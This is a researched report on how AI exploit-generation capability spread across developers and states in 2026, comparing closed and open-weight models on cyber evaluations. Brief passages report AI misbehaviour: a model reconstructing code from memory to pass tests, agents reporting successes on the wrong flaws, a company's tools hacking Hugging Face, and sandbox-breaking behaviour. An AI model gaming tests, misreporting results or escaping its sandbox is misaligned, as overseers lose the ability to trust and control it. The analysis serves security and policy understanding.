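# How AI hacking capabilities spread to other states and developers, and what a developer's silence adds to the risk

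## What an exploit-generation toolkit is and who has announced one

An exploit-generation toolkit is an AI model, together with the software around it, that finds flaws in computer programs and turns them into working attacks with little human help. Such systems became a public concern on 7 April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. It is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it and so has no fix. One of Anthropic's examples let an attacker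 crash a machine remotely and had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post published with the launch, reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this work and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, another developer that improves a general-purpose model enough may produce the same capability without setting out to build a hacking tool.

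Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so Anthropic kept most of the details secret. It published cryptographic hashes of the documents, digital fingerprints it could later use to prove that it had held them on that date. The estimate of how many flaws were serious relied on 198 reports reviewed by hired experts, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. People still disagree about how large an advance Mythos Preview was.

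Anthropic said it held the model back because it had not yet developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to catch up soon, and wanted the owners of important software to start repairs before that happened. Giving selected defenders a capability before it becomes widely available creates a defender-first window. Carlini and colleagues thought that defenders would gain most from such models in the long run, but that attackers might gain first if the leading laboratories released them carelessly. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the case for restriction on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

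The selected defenders joined Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

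None of these partners received the model itself. Mythos Preview is a closed model, meaning outsiders can use it only through its developer's service or a cloud company acting for the developer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produces), run them on their own machines and modify them, and the developer cannot recall them.

### From a flaw to an attack

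Turning a flaw into an attack takes several steps, and success means something different at each. Someone has to find the flaw, then prove that an attacker can reach it, usually with a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the fault. The next step is to write an exploit, which is code that reliably uses the flaw to gain access or control. In the final step, the operation, the attacker enters a real target's network, moves through it and reaches their objective before the defenders remove them.

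Language models became good at finding flaws first, partly because a search can fail many times and still succeed. Anthropic's team ran its system about a thousand times over OpenBSD for under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Results are also easy to check for errors in how a program handles memory, because standard tools flag real faults automatically. Those tools don't flag errors of logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, and the team could not confirm such errors with the same near-certainty.

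The harness, which is the software around a model, does some of the work by giving the model tools, dividing up tasks and checking the results. Anthropic used a simple harness that gave many copies of the model different parts of a program, let each copy test its guesses on an isolated machine, and had another copy filter out mistaken or trivial reports.

Writing an exploit is harder than finding a flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Modern software has layers of defence, so one flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory. An attacker has to combine several flaws, and if one is missing, the rest are of little use. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good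 at finding flaws in the Firefox browser but almost useless at exploiting them. In tests on Firefox's JavaScript engine, run separately from the rest of the browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also found flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. The Linux flaws it did exploit help only someone who already has an account on the machine.

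Even a working exploit may be too unreliable to use. Cheng and colleagues note that stability matters a great deal in the exploits that people buy and sell, because an attacker sometimes gets only one attempt. A model can score well on a test that counts its best result out of several tries and still produce exploits that no professional would risk using on a live target.

Operations require yet another set of skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model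 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

An attacker also doesn't need to master these steps in order. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, and machines stay exposed until their owners install it, so an attacker who can read patches may not need to search for flaws. Attackers can also do without novel exploits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...* that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's tools in a 2025 campaign against roughly 30 targets, with AI handling most of the tactical work. This was before Anthropic had a model that could regularly write exploits.

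In October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran its agents on the Linux kernel. They proposed 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reported. They then tried to exploit the most promising and wrote 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* put the cost at $1.2 million. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used a different flaw from the one assigned. All 948 vulnerabilities give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account, so an outsider would need another way in first.

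### Announcements up to November 2026

OpenAI was already moving in this direction in February, when, Nolan reports, it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. It then introduced a series of models for vetted security professionals. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) opened a limited preview of the next version on 7 May, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. In September GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, reached "Critical", the level above "high". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model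 Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened only some of the model's cyber functions to the public. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented the latest specialised model on 5 November.

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a restricted group of users and Fable 5 to everyone (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). It released versions 5.1 of both on 1 September and versions 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If someone asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit, its filters block the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking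 behavior* (2026).

The Financial Times reported that by August ByteDance, the Chinese firm that owns TikTok, was aiming to build a model close to Mythos in size. A plan to build a model of that size falls well short of a claim to have a hacking capability.

### What "proliferation" can mean

Anthropic warned in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". "Proliferate" can mean that more developers can build the capability, that more people and organisations can use it, or that more copies exist that nobody can take back.

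These can happen separately. When Anthropic widened Project Glasswing in June, it added users but no new builders. A rival that trains a comparable closed model becomes a new builder, but it can still refuse customers or shut the service down. Anthropic used this control in mid-June, when it cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer after an order from the US government. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up this control permanently. A developer would also lose it if someone stole a closed model's parameters, though fewer people might end up with copies.

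How much of the capability people can use also depends on which model they have, so the number of account holders is a poor measure of how many people can use it. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These rates don't measure the quality of the answers.

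Forecasts tend to blur these distinctions. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that "Mythos-level" models would become widely available in the next six to twelve months. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release. On one reading, that release fulfilled the prediction, but Fable's safeguards restrict the capability that made Mythos alarming.

### Discipline and transparency

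The April announcement raises two questions. The first is how quickly and by what routes rival states and firms can obtain a comparable capability, and how much the delay helps defenders. The second is whether a developer that says nothing about such a capability is more dangerous than one that discloses it.

A silent developer is a firm or state body that may have the capability and has disclosed nothing about it. Such a developer may still be disciplined. Discipline is how carefully a developer tests, secures, restricts and monitors a dangerous capability, while transparency is how much it tells outsiders about its capabilities, safeguards and incidents. If a careful, open firm causes less harm than a careless, silent one, we can't tell from that comparison whether care or openness was responsible.

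Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview comes closest to combining discipline with transparency. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that the company restricted access to the model but still published a 244-page model card (a document on a model's abilities and risks), its first for a model it was not releasing commercially. But Bloomberg News reported that a few unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

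OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a developer can be fairly candid and still lose control of what it is testing. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, and said it was disclosing this to be open with the public and security specialists. That same month, according to Axios, it was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This one breach does not show that OpenAI is generally careless.

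Developers that guard a toolkit closely and don't announce it are harder to document. Anthropic was temporarily in a similar position in March 2026, when it was testing Mythos and warning officials privately. The public learned of the model only because the company accidentally exposed a draft announcement, as Nolan describes. An intelligence agency could keep a closely guarded toolkit secret for years.

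The nearest candidate for a developer that is both silent and careless is whoever built a tool that Google found. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported on 17 November that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. The news came from Google rather than the builders, which seems to fit silence. Their carelessness is a guess. An outsider's discovery of the framework hints at poor security, but the builders may have tested it and controlled its use with some care.

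## How far behind the followers are

A capability lag is the time between one model's release and the release of a follower that performs equally well on the same tests. To measure it, an evaluator gives the follower and several older models the same tasks with the same limits, finds the older model whose results are closest to the follower's, and subtracts one release date from the other.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, applies this method to open-weight models. The strongest follower in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least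 ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Those two closed models came out in February, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

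The followers did worse on longer tasks. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which puts the lag at just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. AISI therefore estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

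AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such ranges and many short tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. AISI put no special effort into elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, so it thinks its figures slightly understate what the open-weight models can do. The token limit seems to matter less. When AISI raised it to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the followers still matched the same closed models.

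The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, using different tests (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that CAISI wrote. Private tests are more trustworthy because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training.

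The followers are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Low prices matter most where an attacker can check results automatically and try again after a failure.

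A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only two months apart, but on ExploitGym, a test built on 898 patched vulnerabilities, Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and Mythos Preview in 157. An open-weight model in June 2026 could therefore be four months behind and still be far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. AISI said that its lag figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

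### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the next strong open-weight candidate, Kimi K3, as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models on two tests.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one of them, ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Automatic checks test for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code. The score is the share of these capabilities that a model reaches over all the vulnerabilities, so a model can get a respectable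 score without completing an exploit.

Kimi K3 did that. The table combines the joint assessment with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress on the 32-step network | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |

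Kimi K3 captured the whole network in one of its ten attempts. If that run reached step 32 and the average across all ten was step 17, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. Four closed models had already captured the network, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single success that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview. TechInformed pointed out that this is weak evidence of how reliably the model could attack real corporate networks, because the simulated network was deliberately built with a way through and had no defenders.

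The assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a few tests. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do at full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with the tests.

The institutes did not name the leading US models, which makes the gap easy to misread. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. The leading US models averaged 76.2% in the later report, so they must include something stronger than Mythos Preview, unless the two test set-ups differed a great deal. The set-ups differed a little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24.4% in the later one. If the scores are roughly comparable, Kimi K3 was about 25 points behind Mythos Preview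 and 44 behind the best American models of July.

CAISI also tracks US and Chinese models over time. It combines results from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. This puts models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one would solve it about ten times in eleven. Both countries' trend lines have risen since early 2025, and the Chinese line has stayed below the American one throughout.

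Chinese progress has been uneven. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found it only a modest improvement on the older DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber tasks. Kimi K3's place on the scale is unusually uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggests that K3 does better on general tests than on hacking because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of a Claude model whose filters block offensive cyber requests, but the scores can't show whether that is the cause.

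AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag behind US ones. These are largely the same measurement, because all the open-weight models here are Chinese and all the closed ones are American. Neither measurement includes a strong closed Chinese model.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Around the same time, people began to say that cheap Chinese models had caught up with Mythos. The security company Semgrep titled its blog post on GLM-5.2 "We have Mythos at home". Its test covered insecure direct object references, a common flaw in which an application returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2, given only a plain prompt, got an F1 score of 39%. F1 combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of real flaws it finds. The best result from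 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw, roughly an eighth of the price of the leading closed models.

Semgrep's test is a weak basis for saying that any model matched Mythos Preview. It compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, not with Mythos Preview. The oldest of those three did best, which suggests that the test doesn't track general ability very closely. Semgrep warned that it had run the test only once, on one dataset and one class of flaw. The harness also made far more difference than the two points between GLM-5.2 and Claude. GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53% in a harness that Semgrep had built to direct models to the relevant parts of a program.

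Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison did not think GLM-5.2 had caught up either. He told SC Media that Mythos stood out for turning suspicions into working, verified exploits on a large scale, and that no open-weight model was close to doing that. The ExploitBench results support his view. GLM-5.2 competed with Claude at spotting missing permission checks but completed none of the 41 browser exploits. The claim that a model "matches Mythos" may be true of finding some kinds of flaw but false of exploiting them, and headlines seldom specify which is meant.

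A later test is better evidence that open-weight models are good at finding flaws. In November the Israeli company A Security generated new web applications, which no model could have seen in training, and planted 14 vulnerabilities in each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85, though these figures exclude some costs, including that of finding the leads the models pursued.

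Tests that hide flaws in existing open-source code are less reliable, because a model may remember the original. The security company Irregular checked GLM-5.3 for this and found that the model had used code reconstructed from memory in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and used the remembered code only to support its finding. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate the scores of both leaders and followers.

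### How soon a closed rival caught up

OpenAI needed much less time than the open-weight developers. Within weeks it had GPT-5.5, which was as good as Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but clearly behind it at writing browser exploits. AISI counts both as models of April 2026 and says they made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has ever observed. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, with overlapping margins of error. On ExploitBench, which tests writing browser exploits, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

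OpenAI closed the remaining gap in the summer, when GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, as SC Media reported. A closed American rival was therefore between a few weeks and a few months behind. But OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made in the same month, so the two companies must have been working towards similar capabilities in parallel.

### Whether an open-weight model equalled Mythos Preview in 2026

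If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of equal ability should have appeared between August and November 2026. The obvious candidate is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even with that delay, the parameters came out less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

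In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview had now arrived. They wrote that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily account for a difference that small. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

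In one session looking for unknown flaws with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two vulnerabilities that were already public. That took eight hours of computer work, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

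Anthropic counted successful attempts, which doesn't show how many different vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 exploited. If each of the 41 vulnerabilities got ten attempts, 50 successes could mean that the model exploited five of them every time or 40 of them about once each. Cheng and colleagues had earlier counted vulnerabilities, and found that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 over several trials. Kumari reports no such count for GLM-5.3. The 41 vulnerabilities are also public, and a model from August had more chance to train on material about them than a model from April.

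Anthropic was also testing a competitor. It sells closed models and has argued for restricting this capability, so it has some reason to stress the danger of an open-weight rival. But admitting that someone caught up in under five months does little to help its reputation. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately in September and, according to Fasano and colleagues, also rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

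Broader measures put GLM-5.3 further back. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber capability from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scores highest among the open-weight models, at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, the closed models reached that level in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was public. Open-weight models seem relatively weak at hacking, since Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of only four months in general capability since January 2026.

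Long attacks remain hard for them as well. Irregular tests models on scenarios that require completing several dependent stages of an attack. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of these scenarios, although it often got through the early stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, which Help Net Security reports is Irregular's best result yet for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

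In November the evaluation company Vals compared DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to approved users, on two simulated company networks. The OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED. On the harder network, where the attacker had to pass from one company into another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. DeepSeek was surprisingly close to a closed model much newer than Mythos Preview, but networks that separate two models by only eight points may be too easy to show the full difference.

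AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates a company with strong security controls and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the first results, from early December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended.

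The reported results cover only OpenAI models, so they give no new figure for the lag, but they do show how much the leading models have improved. GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by the summer, yet it failed every run on Zero Energy, so an open-weight model that only matches Mythos Preview would probably fail Zero Energy too.

An open-weight model very probably equalled Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits by the end of August, near the early end of the range implied by AISI's figure for the lag. The evidence is thinner for long attacks. Kimi K3 captured the 32-step network in one of ten attempts in July, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten in April, but these are too few attempts to show that the models differ. GLM-5.3's progress in Irregular's scenarios resembles what closed models achieved well before April. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model equals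 Mythos Preview across the full range of hacking tasks.

### How the forecasts did

On 22 May, Anthropic forecast that Mythos-level models would spread in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-level, as Anthropic's September post implies, the forecast was about three months too slow. If "Mythos-level" means matching Mythos on a broad range of tests, the forecast was still unresolved in early December. SC Media understood Anthropic to mean that many other companies would develop such models in that time, and two or three companies would not be enough to meet that forecast.

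In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). This prediction can't really be scored, because almost any date in the following year would fit it, including GLM-5.3's arrival about two months later. The warning was also about specialised models, while the models that alarmed people in 2026 were mostly general-purpose.

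None of the measurements supports the bolder claim that Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security company Securin, made to SC Media in the summer: "What's frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks." Even the most favourable comparison for GLM-5.3 gives a lag of more than four months. Dennison's remark that nothing open-weight was close to Mythos at generating exploits described the models available then, not future ones. It was right about GLM-5.2, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 contradicted it before the end of September.

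AISI's measured lag turned out to be the best guide, though AISI had not offered it as a forecast of this event. Relying on it too heavily next time would be rash, because the figure is based on two open-weight models, and the stronger one, GLM-5.2, comes from Z.ai, which also made GLM-5.3. If Z.ai slowed down or stopped publishing its parameters, the measured lag could lengthen even if Chinese developers were still able to build the same models.

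### Models that nobody outside can test

This method works only if the evaluator can run the follower's model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It could not do that with a model that a company kept for internal use or that an intelligence agency had trained in secret. Even an announcement doesn't help much without access. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented a system called Tulongfeng, which its founder Zhou Hongyi described as China's version of Mythos, but an evaluator can't measure a system's capabilities from its founder's description.

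Release dates can also be misleading for models that do become public. Anthropic was already testing Mythos in March, before the announcement that everyone counts from, and Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before anyone could download it. When both the leader and the follower have unreleased models, the gap between the two countries' best systems could be longer or shorter than the gap measured from public dates.

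A public test gives only the latest possible date at which someone else first had a capability like that of Mythos Preview, because a hidden model could have reached it earlier. A defender who assumes that attackers had nothing comparable until the end of August is therefore assuming that every state programme was slower than Z.ai.

A secret programme could use an existing model instead of training its own. Semgrep's results show how much a better harness can add to an available model, and AISI did not try to optimise the open-weight models it tested. An agency could download GLM-5.3, spend months building tools around it and get much better performance than any public evaluation has recorded.

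## Building a comparable system independently

An agency that builds its tools around GLM-5.3 leaves the hardest part, the model, to Z.ai, but a rival that wants its own toolkit has to supply everything. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides a vulnerability-finding system into a model, a general-purpose harness and a "playbook" of specialist knowledge about how to look for flaws. To produce the model, the builder needs a strong base of general coding skill, practice tasks whose results a machine can check, and computing power for training. It then needs more computing power to run the model, because a search can take thousands of attempts, and it needs people who can judge which results matter.

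A rival can partly make up for a weakness in one component with strength in another. If a well-designed harness could make a mediocre model as dangerous as Mythos Preview, many organisations could already build a comparable toolkit. Otherwise, only those that can train or obtain a leading model could do so.

### Exploit skill as a by-product

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview's exploit skill came with its general improvement, and the way developers train coding models makes this believable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Software suits this method because a test either passes or fails. To pass the harder tests, a model has to read unfamiliar code, identify a likely cause of the bug, run the code, examine the error and try again, sometimes for hours. Writing an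 exploit involves much the same steps, and the result is often just as easy to check.

Any firm that sells a coding assistant has commercial reasons to do this training and would struggle to leave out the hacking skill. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) note in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that AISI suggested much the same after testing GPT-5.5 in April. That would also explain why two companies reached similar levels of hacking capability in the same month.

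The evidence is still indirect because outsiders can't see what Anthropic trained the model on. A model that met many security problems among its ordinary coding tasks would still count as "not explicitly trained" for hacking. It is also hard to predict when a model will gain the skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, yet the model completed no browser exploits in the July tests. A developer may not know whether its model has the capability until it runs the right test.

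### What a harness can do for a weaker model

Within two days of the Mythos announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, argued that the system around a model mattered more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, another got part of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

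Critics objected that Fort had told the models where to look. He had isolated the relevant function and explained what it did, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole programs. A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, adds that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw named the faulty operation. Fort had acknowledged that he isolated the code, and that he had not shown that these models could find the flaw or build a working exploit on their own. He then gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code, as a reader had suggested. Three of the six models he tested this way reported a vulnerability in it every time. Their success on the original code is less impressive if they would have reported a vulnerability anyway.

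Semgrep tried a fairer version of the test. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and a set of tools, and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities. According to the same essay, none found either flaw. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company Vidoc used its own set-up, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The difference in Opus 4.6's results suggests that the set-up matters a great deal even for a strong model.

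Fort answered the objection by searching a whole program, the FreeBSD kernel. His scanner, described in *System Over Model*, has a cheap model write a security briefing on each file, look for flaws in the file, and then review its own findings sceptically over several rounds. He ran it on all of the kernel's roughly 35,000 files. It produced hundreds of candidate flaws, and he examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants. A number were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the test runs cost less than $100 in total.

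The review stage clearly helped. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model, had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three runs. With the scanner, it correctly passed the repaired file in all three, but it became a little worse at finding the original flaw, catching it in two of three runs. However, when Fort tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful. He doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement.

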